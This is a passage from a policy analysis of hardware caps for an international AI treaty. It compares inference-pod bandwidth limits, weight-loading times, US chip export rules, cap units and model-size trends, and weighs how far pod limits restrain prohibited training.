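Lucid sets the limit at 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction. This is at least twice the highest traffic in its estimate and more than 20 times the traffic for text. The limit applies to the average over 60 seconds, so short bursts can exceed it.

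Lucid's limit is 1,000 times as high as the 2024 proposal's, even though its pod has fewer chips. Faster hardware and a different model account for a factor of about 11, since the rack reads 450,000 tokens per second instead of 40,000. The rest comes from what the two proposals count. Lucid allows about six times as many bytes per token, its allowance for images multiplies the limit by another 11, and its larger headroom multiplies it by 1.4. Most of the difference would exist even if the hardware had not improved, and negotiators could avoid much of the risk to inference by making generous assumptions at the start.

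Some of Lucid's assumptions are generous. It assumes the rack reads prompts all the time at 50 per cent of peak speed, while Scher and Thiergart use 20 per cent as an example of average utilisation during inference. But its estimate for outgoing traffic leaves out generated images and video. By the prototype's figures, a 72-GPU rack that made images five times as fast per GPU as the A100s would send out about 125 megabytes per second, which is the entire limit. An operator could serve image models from separate pods under extra supervision, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, but the limit would then no longer be the same for everyone.

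Nobody has implemented Lucid's design or tested it against an adversary. Lucid used an AI model to generate the appendix containing these calculations. The steps are simple enough to check by hand, and the totals follow from the inputs, but the inputs for images and embeddings are estimates rather than measurements from a working service. Negotiators could add headroom, but a looser limit slows a prohibited training run less.

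### Changes to how operators serve models

Besides limiting bandwidth, Lucid requires each pod to become what the company calls a "pure inference appliance", which receives requests, returns answers and has no other connection to the outside. This affects agents most. When a model needs to search the web or run a program, the pod can only output a description of the action. Software outside the pod carries it out and sends the result back as a new request.

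Lucid considers this the most burdensome requirement for AI companies. It expects little trouble for text generation, classification and embeddings, but more for services that read directly from a database or keep information about a user's session inside the pod. Engineers would also lose the ability to debug a running system interactively or install software on it as needed. The company thinks modest changes would suffice for most services, but it hasn't done a full analysis. Another requirement is that a router assign every request to a random pod. This means pods have to reread long conversations from the beginning, which takes more compute as contexts grow.

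These changes take engineering time at the start, and some may delay each step of an agent's work. None of them depends on how many GPUs the pod contains, so a company that had adapted its software to a 72-GPU pod wouldn't have to adapt it again for a larger one.

### Loading the weights

The comparison between prompts and gradients leaves out one large transfer that lawful inference can't do without. Before a pod can answer anything, the model's weights have to get into it. The time this takes is the size of the weights divided by the permitted data rate:

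| Weights | 125 KB/s | 1 MB/s | 125 MB/s (1 Gbps) | 50 GB/s (400 Gbps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 810 GB | 75 days | 9 days | 1.8 hours | 16 seconds |
| 6 trillion parameters, 6 TB | 556 days | 69 days | 13 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10 trillion parameters, 10 TB | 926 days | 116 days | 22 hours | 3.3 minutes |

The last column is the ordinary network speed in Scher and Thiergart's example. The Llama model has two bytes per weight and the others have one.

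At the two lower limits, a pod would be useless without an exception. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this for Llama under their own limit. In the prototype, the initial loading of even small models also exceeded 1 megabyte per second.

Lucid's design makes no exception for loading a new model, but its limit is high enough to make loading possible. If a rack stood idle for 13 hours each time it received a new model, the operator would lose a little under 2 per cent of the rack's time with monthly changes and about 8 per cent with weekly ones. The operator might avoid most of this loss by sending the new model to the additional 17 terabytes of memory attached to the rack's ordinary processors while the old model continued to serve users. This would take about 14 hours if the incoming traffic were mostly text, and about 26 if the rack were reading as many images as Lucid thinks possible.

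Restarts are harder to plan for. The pod in Lucid's example has 4 terabytes of fast storage, too little for a 6-terabyte model, so after a power failure the weights would have to come through the throttled connection again. More storage inside the pod would solve this, but Lucid wants inspectors to limit that storage. Operators would also struggle to move racks between models as demand changes during the day.

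Loading time is the only drawback of a boundary limit that clearly grows with model size. With the limit fixed at 1 gigabit per second, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes 22 hours to load, while one with 6 trillion takes 13. Without the limit, the difference would be about a minute.

An exception for loading removes nearly all of this delay. Scher and Thiergart would let operators occasionally switch a pod to its ordinary speed, for example once every 48 hours, though they leave the details to later work. At 400 gigabits per second, even the 10-terabyte model loads in less than four minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest either permitting occasional bursts or judging traffic by its total over a longer time. The second option helps only if the allowed total is large enough. One of their alerts goes off at 2 gigabytes in an hour, and loading 6 terabytes at that rate would take 125 days.

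Their third option is to send the weights first to a server that the inspectors trust. The inspectors would confirm that the weights may enter the pod and then pass them on at full speed. This would work for a model of any size, but it would give outsiders access to the weights, which AI companies guard closely. Lucid lists avoiding such access as an advantage of its own design. Weights also travel only into the pod, so an agreement could set a higher limit for incoming data than for outgoing data. Scher and Thiergart recommend separate limits for a different reason, which is that pods that write long answers send out very little data.

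## The case that a cap must move with the hardware

Supporters of boundary limits have already had to raise their own numbers within two years. The case for regular revision also has a legal precedent. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips based partly on the speed of their links, and about a year later it dropped that test.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, set out the original test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China only if its links to other chips, except memory chips, carried at least 600 gigabytes per second in total, counting both directions, and its computing score was at least 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip could reach 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations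 per second or 600 trillion eight-bit ones.

NVIDIA's A100, with links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and its H100, with links of 900, met both conditions. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that kept the computing power that mattered for AI but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s by adapting its software to the slower links.

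The same rule had a lower tier for exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea. Under that tier, a chip needed a licence if it reached either a modest computing rate or a link rate of 150 gigabytes per second. If the rule for China had also used "or" instead of "and", slower links would not have exempted the H800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect in November 2023. The bureau explained that it had learned of more chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already restricted. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it was removing the "interconnect bandwidth" parameter because of public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. The 2023 rule is inconsistent on this point, because the bureau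 tells one commenter that it is keeping the transfer-rate test, but the new thresholds don't include one.

Under those thresholds, a data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more needs a licence whatever the speed of its links. A chip with a score of 1,600 or more also needs one if its performance density, the score divided by the area of the die in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The bureau added the density test so that buyers couldn't get around the rule by combining many smaller chips. A second tier covers somewhat weaker chips, starting at a score of 2,400 for those of moderate density. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a score of 2,368 and the same 900-gigabyte-per-second links as the H100.

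This history supports only part of the case for revision. The bureau dropped the link test because it had failed to keep useful training chips out of China, and did not include the cost of inference among its stated reasons. The test failed before hardware could outgrow it, because a manufacturer could design a chip to fall just below a single threshold. But if governments had applied the limit of 600 gigabytes per second to all chips and kept it, progress in hardware would have made it much more restrictive. A chip just below the limit has about the same link speed as an A100, two-thirds that of an H100 and a third that of a Blackwell GPU. It has a sixth of the 3,600 gigabytes per second that NVIDIA first announced for a Rubin GPU, or a fifth of the later figure of 3,000.

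### The unit decides which way a cap drifts

A size limit can drift in either direction, depending on its unit. Suppose that negotiators had wanted to allow one GB200 NVL72 rack and nothing larger. They could have written the limit as 72 packages, as 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory, or as about 180 H100-equivalents. All three describe the same rack. For the Rubin generation they describe very different systems:

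| Limit set to allow one GB200 rack | Rubin packages allowed | Computing power, compared with the GB200 rack | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 packages | 72 | 5 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 13.5 TB of memory | 46 | 3.2 times | about the same | 1.5 times |
| 180 H100-equivalents | 14 | about the same | 0.3 times | 0.5 times |

These figures use NVIDIA's peak rates for four-bit arithmetic, which are 10 petaflops for a Blackwell GPU and 50 for a Rubin GPU. An H100 reaches about 0.99 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. Under the export rule's scoring method, a Blackwell GPU therefore counts as about 2.5 H100s and a Rubin GPU as about 12.6.

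The limit in packages loosens with each generation for both training and inference, but the limit in H100-equivalents severely harms inference. Manufacturers have increased computing power much faster than memory, so an operator who has to hold computing power constant loses more than two-thirds of the memory and half the bandwidth, the two resources that decode depends on. Fourteen Rubin GPUs have about 4 terabytes of memory in total, too little for the 6-terabyte model in Lucid's example, which the GB200 rack could hold easily.

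A memory limit works better than either. It allows fewer packages with each hardware generation, but those packages can read the same amount of memory faster, so a model that fitted under the limit in one generation still fits in the next and can run faster. The limit becomes a burden only if operators need more memory because their models, contexts or batches have grown.

The effect of a cap also depends on which number format it counts. American export law already contains something close to a size limit. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). Neither figure counts four-bit arithmetic, so a fivefold gain there would not change a system's legal status. A limit in H100-equivalents that counts the shortest format has the opposite problem, because a gain in four-bit inference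 uses up the allowance even if the chip trains no faster.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its fixed thresholds to catch more and more products, so the rule made some allowance for better hardware from the day it was published. It excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their score is below 4,800. The stated purpose was to keep the new thresholds from gradually spreading to ordinary chips as those improved. For faster chips outside data centres, the exporter only has to give notice.

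### Sixteen H100s become one Rubin GPU

The draft treaty that MIRI's researchers published in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s are two ordinary servers, the same number that Meta used to serve Llama 3.1 405B. With newer chips the threshold covers far less:

| What 16 H100s provide | Amount | In Blackwell packages | In Rubin packages |
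|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, by the export rule's score | about 253,000 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Memory | 1,280 GB | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | about 54 TB/s | 6.7 | 2.8 |

Measured by computing power, an operator could have six Blackwell packages below the threshold but only one Rubin package. NVIDIA lists a lower four-bit rate for Rubin in training, 35 petaflops, but even at that rate two packages would exceed 16 H100-equivalents. A definition that used only 16-bit arithmetic would allow more packages, because most of NVIDIA's recent gains have come in shorter number formats.

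Llama 3.1 405B ran on 16 H100s in 2024. It needs 405 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per weight, but the largest group of Rubin GPUs below the same threshold is a single package with 288 gigabytes, so the model would not fit. The threshold would be very severe if it were a ceiling on inference.

The draft's threshold, however, decides which groups of chips governments have to monitor and doesn't limit how large a group can be. The draft prohibits a group above 16 H100-equivalents unless it is in a declared facility, where inspectors can watch it and operators may go on running permitted models. It restricts training separately, by the number of operations in a run.

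The tightening threshold therefore affects who comes under inspection more than how well models run. A university with one eight-GPU H100 server was well below the threshold. A single eight-GPU Rubin server would be equivalent to about 100 H100s, or about six times the threshold. Small operators would have to move their chips to a monitored site or rent computing power from a company that has one. Little would change for large AI companies, since a single rack of any recent generation was already far above the threshold.

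Leaving the number unchanged is also easier to defend when exceeding it triggers only monitoring. One Rubin package can do roughly as much training as a dozen H100s, and inspectors looking for hidden training have no reason to ignore that capacity because it comes in one package. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might train a large model together over long distances, and that governments may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. A threshold counted in packages would instead exempt more computing power every year.

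### Seventy-two chips against 384

A treaty would also have to be acceptable to countries with different hardware. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips, while NVIDIA's GB200 rack links 72 chips. By widely cited estimates, the Huawei system delivers about 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic and the NVIDIA rack about 180, so Huawei uses 5.3 times as many chips to get 1.7 times the computing power.

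A limit of 72 packages would allow NVIDIA's entire rack but less than a fifth of Huawei's system. Those 72 Huawei chips would have about 31 per cent of the computing power of NVIDIA's rack. If negotiators raised the limit to 384 to accommodate Huawei's system, an operator with Blackwell GPUs could link enough of them for 960 petaflops, more than three times as much as Huawei's system. The gap would be wider with Rubin GPUs.

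A cap set in other units would still favor one side, though which side depends on the unit. A limit of 180 petaflops would allow about 230 Huawei chips. At 128 gigabytes each, they would have roughly 29 terabytes of memory, more than twice as much as the American rack has for the same computing power. However, the Chinese operator would have to connect three times as many chips and supply the electricity to run them. A memory limit of 13.5 terabytes would allow 105 Huawei chips, with less than half of the American rack's computing power.

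The gap is also likely to change after the signing. One commenter in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule predicted that pressure on China would grow as foreign chips pulled further ahead of those Chinese developers could get. Another quoted the American aim of keeping "as large a lead as possible". As long as export controls serve that aim, a cap counted in packages gives the country with the better chips a larger allowance each year. China would have good reason to object to a cap that moved with NVIDIA's product line, and the United States would object to one that moved with Huawei's chip count.

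Limits measured in computing power seem the easiest to present as equal, because they give each side the same capacity for training, which the treaty exists to control. They also do the most harm to inference as hardware improves. Negotiators could reduce this conflict by setting one limit on computing power to restrain training and a separate, generous limit on memory, but they would still have to revise the first whenever manufacturers increased computing power faster than memory.

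### Ways to revise a cap

A formula could do some of this automatically. Lucid Computing would fit each pod to the largest model that the treaty allows operators to serve, and it recommends that the parties recalculate the data limit from current chips, current model designs and the amount of storage in each pod. A simple version of such a formula for pod size is:

packages allowed = (size of the largest permitted model × allowance for KV caches) ÷ memory per package

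In Lucid's example, a 6-terabyte model is allowed 13.5 terabytes of memory, or 2.25 times its size. That comes to 72 Blackwell packages or 47 Rubin packages. With one-terabyte packages, as NVIDIA planned for Rubin Ultra, it would come to 14. The permitted memory stays the same unless the largest permitted model grows. An effective halt would remove that reason for raising the cap, one of the main ones, because nobody could lawfully train a bigger model. The only remaining reasons would be longer contexts, larger batches or a demand for faster answers.

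Two practical problems would still create pressure to raise the number. First, NVIDIA sells Rubin racks with 72 packages, not 47. An operator would have to disable 25 of them, or negotiators would have to accept a pod with 20.7 terabytes, about 50% more than the formula allows. Second, the formula depends on an honest figure for the size of the largest model. AI companies rarely publish that figure, so Lucid had to estimate it. If a company overstated the size of its model, the formula would allow larger pods for everyone.

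Scheduled review needs no formula, but treaty members would have to agree on any changes. US export controls on chips give some idea of the work involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 relevant submissions on its 2022 rule, sorted them into 78 topics and consulted its technical advisers on how to calculate a chip's performance. American law requires the bureau to keep evaluating such controls, and it promised to reconsider numerical parameters over time. It still took a year to replace one set of numbers with another, even though it is a single agency and could put a rule into force before inviting comments.

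If the parties fail to agree, the effect depends on the limit's unit. A limit in packages becomes looser during a deadlock, so a government that wants more room for training can refuse to negotiate, whereas a limit in H100-equivalents becomes tighter, so AI companies and their governments have to ask for relief, and rivals can demand something in return. Negotiators could write a default into the treaty, for example that the memory limit rises by a fixed percentage each year unless the parties vote otherwise, but they would have to guess the percentage in advance.

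A known review date also changes what people buy. The bureau refused to delay its 2022 rule by six months because buyers in China would have used the time to stockpile equipment. Operators who expected a stricter cap would likewise try to install large systems before it took effect, and those who expected a looser one might postpone purchases.

Negotiated exceptions could deal with individual cases between reviews. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let an operator apply for a higher data rate, and a treaty could do the same for pod size. The American procedure for exporting less powerful chips is a possible model. An exporter notifies the government before the first shipment under an order and can go ahead if officials raise no objection within 25 days. A pod operator could likewise notify inspectors about a new rack, which they would have to refuse by a deadline if they objected.

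That would be quick for the operator, but each exception gives other operators an argument for their own. The inspectors would also need details that the applicant wants to keep secret, such as model size and context length. If they granted an exception to every buyer of NVIDIA's newest rack, vendors would in effect be setting the cap.

### A pod large enough to train a model

A cap that follows the vendors' products would allow more inference, but it would also allow more training inside each pod, where a boundary limit has no effect. The amount of training is easy to estimate:

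operations = peak rate × share of the peak actually used × time

Lucid Computing assumes that training runs at 40 per cent of the peak rate, in line with what Meta achieved for Llama 3.1 405B. Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Pod | Peak rate | Operations in 90 days | Time for a run the size of GPT-4's |
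|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 0.72 exaflops | 2 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| Google TPU 8i | about 12 exaflops | 4 × 10^25 | about 7 weeks |
| Google Ironwood | 42.5 exaflops | 1.3 × 10^26 | about 2 weeks |

An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, and the TPU 8i is a newer Google chip for inference. The first row may be too high by a factor of two. Lucid uses 720 petaflops as the rack's eight-bit rate, but NVIDIA's four-bit figure of 10 petaflops per GPU also adds up to 720, and chips usually run eight-bit arithmetic at half the four-bit speed. If the rack's eight-bit rate is half of 720 petaflops, a GPT-4-sized run on one rack would take more than four years.

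Even so, the difference between the rows is large. If a treaty limited pods to one GB200 rack, an operator could not train another GPT-4 inside a pod within any useful time. If it instead accepted Ironwood pods because Google sells them for inference, one pod could finish six such runs in 90 days. NVIDIA also plans larger domains. Eight GB200 racks in a single domain of 576 GPUs could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days by Lucid's figures, or half that by the lower estimate, and Rubin Ultra chips will presumably be faster.

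Larger pods also make it easier to train a model across several pods. Lucid's design relies on each pod being too small to hold the model being trained. Its example is a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its estimate for the current frontier. Training this model requires at least 8 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, or 480 terabytes in total. The operator has to divide this among several pods, so the data for every token have to pass through the throttled connections from one pod to the next and back.

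The random router adds to the delay. If only one pod in 36 holds the next part of the model, an operator has to send the data about 36 times, on average, before they reach a pod that can use them. Lucid's formula for the speed of training is:

tokens per second per pod = data limit × share of pods holding a given part ÷ (2 × (number of parts − 1) × bytes per token)

With a data limit of 125 megabytes per second and about 32 kilobytes per token, the results for NVIDIA's systems are as follows:

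| Pod | GPU memory | Pods needed to hold the model | Training speed per pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 13.5 TB | 36 | 1.5 tokens per second |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20.7 TB | 24 | 3.6 tokens per second |
| Kyber NVL144 | 144 TB | 4 | 190 tokens per second |
| NVL576 | 576 TB | 1 | not limited by the boundary |

Without any restrictions, a GB200 rack would process about 12,000 tokens per second. Lucid's cautious estimate is that an operator who broke the rules on a pod of the GB200's size would still need at least 350 times as long as normal to train a model, even with compression and the rack's other memory. Raising the cap from 13.5 to 20.7 terabytes would let operators use a complete Vera Rubin rack and make such training a little over twice as fast, which is still hopelessly slow. Raising it to the memory planned for Kyber would make training more than 100 times as fast. The whole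 model would fit into one NVL576 domain, and an Ironwood pod, with 1,770 terabytes, could hold three copies.

(The Kyber and NVL576 figures again assume four-die packages, so the systems that NVIDIA builds may have less memory.)

### How far the objection reaches

A cap can move with the hardware without matching the size of vendors' largest pods. If negotiators applied the memory formula to Ironwood, they would allow about 70 chips for a 6-trillion-parameter model. These could perform about 10^24 operations in 90 days, less than a hundredth of what the full pod could do. Google already rents out small slices of a pod, so such a limit wouldn't require new chips, although inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had rejoined the slices. The objection is strong against a cap that rises to fit whatever manufacturers sell, but much weaker against one that rises only when permitted inference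 needs more memory.

The strength of this argument also depends on what the treaty is supposed to prevent. Lucid wants to stop models larger than today's frontier, and takes a run of 10^27 operations as typical. One GB200 rack would need 110 years for that, and even a full Ironwood pod would need almost two. A pod that can repeat GPT-4's training is therefore a tolerable risk for this purpose, but it wouldn't be for a treaty that tried to halt all large training runs. The risk also grows if researchers find ways to train a better model with the same number of operations, because every permitted pod could then produce a more capable model. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a training run only as a rough proxy for danger, and list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties for verification.

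A treaty could rely on other checks for training inside a pod. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done. Inspectors repeat a sample of the work in a facility that both sides trust, and the operator then has to show that the hours left over would be too few for a prohibited run. Lucid also leaves training inside a single pod to a later stage, when inspectors would recompute some of the pod's answers.

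These checks would have to be very thorough. By Lucid's figures, a run the size of GPT-4's takes about 1.4 million GPU-hours on Blackwell chips. If inspectors failed to account for 1 per cent of the time in a fleet of 10,000 racks, the missing hours would reach that total in eight days. A small pod size provides a second safeguard, because those hours would be spread across thousands of separate racks and the operator couldn't easily combine them.

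The protection from this separation is less certain for models that fit into one pod. At the same 8 bytes per parameter, a GB200 rack has enough memory to train a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters. Many racks could each hold a complete copy and exchange updates only occasionally. At one byte per parameter, an update would be 1.7 terabytes and take just under four hours to send within Lucid's limit, so racks could exchange updates a few times a day. Lucid Computing expects the limit and the random router to prevent efficient training across pods even for models of this size, but its calculations cover only the much larger model. However, it notes that the largest public runs of this kind have trained models of about 10 billion parameters, so nobody has shown that the method works at 170 times that size.

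The additional checks would burden inference too. Recomputing answers takes GPUs that could otherwise serve customers, and developers would have to remove sources of randomness from their software so that the results matched. Scher and Thiergart say most of the verification methods they examined need years of research before governments could use them. If a treaty came into force before then, negotiators would have to rely more on the size limit and would have less freedom to raise it when a new rack came on the market.

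## Whether models outgrow a fixed number of chips

A cap of 72 chips, or of eight, still allows more total memory as manufacturers add memory to each chip. Models have also grown, so the cap becomes a burden only if the memory a leading model needs grows faster than the memory in the permitted group. This can be calculated for models with published sizes, but for the leading American models it depends on outsiders' guesses.

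### Memory in eight chips and in 72

NVIDIA's DGX H100, an eight-GPU server from 2022, has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to the company's guide. For later eight-GPU servers, NVIDIA lists 1.4 terabytes with the B200, 2.1 with the B300 and 2.3 with Rubin, though the Rubin figure is preliminary. Memory per eight-GPU server has therefore grown 3.6-fold in about four years, or 38 per cent a year. In late October 2026, Oracle's cloud offered Rubin racks to customers but only planned to offer the eight-GPU Rubin server, according to a joint announcement carried by Investing News Network.

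NVIDIA's documents differ slightly on how much memory the 72-GPU GB200 rack has. A datasheet from NVIDIA (2026) gives "up to 13.5 TB", while the product page lists 13.4, which matches NVIDIA's figure of 372 gigabytes for each pair of GPUs. The Vera Rubin rack, also with 72 GPUs, has 20.7 terabytes, 54 per cent more. Nearly all of that increase came with the generation in between, the GB300, which already had 288 gigabytes per GPU, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) reports. Rubin has the same amount. Memory per package grows in jumps, so operators limited to a fixed number of packages get no more memory between jumps.

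The next jump in memory should come with Rubin Ultra. Wccftech reported that NVIDIA's 2025 plan called for 1 terabyte per package, which would give 8 terabytes across eight packages and 72 terabytes across 72. Those capacities depend on a four-die design that NVIDIA has reportedly cancelled.

### Which models fit

The space that a model's weights take up follows from two numbers:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

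The sizes of open-weight models are public because anyone can download the weights. The largest, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to the page that accompanies its weights (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). DeepSeek reports 1.6 trillion for its V4-Pro. The newest large release, Large 4 from the French company Mistral, has 1 trillion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). For closed models there are only estimates, such as the 6 trillion parameters that Lucid Computing assumes for Anthropic's Fable.

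| Model | Released | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 0.405 trillion | 0.81 TB | 0.41 TB | 0.20 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.671 trillion | 1.34 TB | 0.67 TB | 0.34 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |
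| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Fable (Lucid's estimate) | 2026 | 6 trillion | 12 TB | 6 TB | 3 TB |
| Ten times Fable | Hypothetical | 60 trillion | 120 TB | 60 TB | 30 TB |

Some memory has to stay free for KV caches. In Lucid's example, the weights take up 44 per cent of a GB200 rack's memory. If weights are limited to half the memory, a group of chips can serve one trillion parameters per terabyte at four bits, 500 billion at eight bits and 250 billion at 16 bits.

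| Group | GPU memory | Largest comfortable model at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100 | 0.64 TB | 0.16 trillion | 0.32 trillion | 0.64 trillion |
| 8 B200 | 1.4 TB | 0.35 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| 8 B300 | 2.1 TB | 0.53 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| 8 Rubin | 2.3 TB | 0.58 trillion | 1.15 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
| 72 GPUs (GB200 rack) | 13.4 TB | 3.4 trillion | 6.7 trillion | 13.4 trillion |
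| 72 GPUs (Rubin rack) | 20.7 TB | 5.2 trillion | 10.4 trillion | 20.7 trillion |

A Rubin rack has room for every open-weight model in the first table, even at 16 bits, and for Lucid's version of Fable at eight bits. Eight Rubin packages can comfortably serve Mistral Large 4 at eight bits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at four. Kimi K3's weights also fit at four bits, but they take up about 60 per cent of the memory, which leaves less for users' conversations. A model with 6 trillion parameters doesn't fit in eight packages at all.

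Lower precision has offset much of the growth in model size. At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 405B needed two H100 servers. Two years later, Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters but takes up less than twice as much memory, because Moonshot AI distributes it with four-bit weights. A catalogue of models for Dell hardware lists Dell's B300 server as suitable for it. The largest open-weight model has therefore gone from needing two eight-GPU servers to needing one.

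### Why the halvings stop

A weight stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 values, compared with 256 in eight bits and only 16 in four bits. To make up for the coarse steps, four-bit formats give each small block of weights a shared scale factor, which the chip multiplies back in. The scale factors also take up space. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026), a paper on running four-bit models on eight-bit hardware, gives a total of between 4.09 and 4.25 bits per weight for one common format.

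The same paper shows that the accuracy lost by converting a model to four bits depends on which parts are converted. In a 125-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba's Qwen family, converting all the large matrices raised prediction error by 10 to 12 per cent. Converting only the experts that the router chooses among changed the error by less than 1 per cent.

Developers use this difference when they choose how many bits to give each part of a model. DeepSeek stores V4-Pro's experts in four bits and most of the rest in eight. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden reasoning in language models, used a four-bit copy of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 that keeps attention and the experts shared by all tokens at 16 bits. The experts that the router chooses among hold most of the weights in these models, so the average stays close to four bits per weight. Moonshot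 AI used four-bit weights in the later stages of training Kimi K3 so that the model could adapt to the rounding.

The next halving would leave two bits, or four possible values for each weight. NVIDIA's specification for Rubin lists no number format shorter than four bits, but software can still store weights in a shorter format and expand them just before the arithmetic, as it does with the four-bit copy of Kimi K2. Accuracy is the bigger obstacle, since four bits already cause errors when developers apply them to the whole model. Even if somebody solved this, going from four bits to two would at most halve the weights' size, and going to one bit, the minimum, would at most halve it again.

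Going from 16 bits to four cut memory needs by a factor of four, about the same gain as four years of growth in memory per package. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have already used most of that saving, so if their next models are twice as large, they will need roughly twice the memory.

### A model ten times larger

Lucid's hypothetical model has 60 trillion parameters. At four bits each, its weights would take up 30 terabytes, nearly 50% more than a Rubin rack holds. Storing the weights would take 105 Rubin packages, and serving the model comfortably would take 209.

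NVIDIA lists up to another 54 terabytes of memory attached to the rack's CPUs, so the model would fit. But each CPU reads its memory at only 1.2 terabytes per second. All 36 together reach about 43 terabytes per second, compared with 1,400 for the GPUs. In a large batch nearly every expert is in use, so each decode step requires all the weights. Even if the GPUs' memory held nothing but weights, more than 9 terabytes of weights would remain in CPU memory, and reading them would take over a fifth of a second. Each user would get fewer than five tokens per second. Operators could keep rarely used experts in CPU memory, but they could not serve the whole model this way at a speed most customers would accept.

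With a terabyte per package, 60 packages would be enough, so the model would fit under a cap of 72. If NVIDIA's next package has only half a terabyte, 72 of them would hold 36 terabytes, which is enough for the weights but leaves little memory for serving users. Whether a 72-package cap could accommodate a tenfold larger model therefore depends on the memory in a package that NVIDIA has yet to ship.

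### Models have shrunk before

Models do not necessarily keep growing. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) reports that leading models grew a thousandfold from GPT-1 to GPT-3, then another tenfold to about 1.8 trillion parameters with GPT-4 in March 2023. At that pace, the largest would have approached 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. But Erdil estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

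Erdil inferred these sizes from prices and speeds. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60. He compared these figures with a model of the cost of serving GPT-4, and smaller versions of it, on NVIDIA's H200 chips. He estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though he warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of two. Open-weight models also suggested that newer models could be smaller without being worse, since Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

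His main explanation is the demand for inference. When serving a model costs more than training it, a developer saves money by training a smaller model on more data. Developers also learned to train small models on the output of large ones, which is called distillation. Reasoning models strengthened the incentive to keep models small, because they generate many tokens that the user never reads. Researchers had also revised their estimates of the best balance between model size and training data, a one-time change that favoured smaller models.

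Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking. He gave an 80 per cent probability that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4, and 60 per cent that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. The first forecast is hard to check because the companies don't publish model sizes. ITC.ua's *Alibaba introduces Qwen-3 AI with 1 trillion parameters* puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 5 to 7 trillion parameters but gives no source. Lucid's figure of 6 trillion for Fable would fit both forecasts. Erdil's method of inferring size from speed has also become less reliable, since a company can now serve a large model quickly by running it on a 72-GPU rack.

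Open-weight models grew in 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the largest when it appeared, well above the 1.1 trillion parameters of Kimi K2.6, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Three months later Kimi K3 exceeded its size, and another Chinese company, MiniMax, was preparing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, as NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports. Mistral's models grew from 675 billion parameters, the figure in Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), to a trillion in 11 months.

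Small models remain useful alongside large ones. DeepSeek released V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, at the same time as V4-Pro. It says V4-Flash reasons about as well as V4-Pro when given more reasoning tokens, but has less knowledge and does worse on the most complicated agent tasks. At about four bits per weight, V4-Flash would fit on a single Rubin package. A strict cap would push operators towards models like this one, which would mainly hurt customers who need the larger model's knowledge.

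### When a cap would bind

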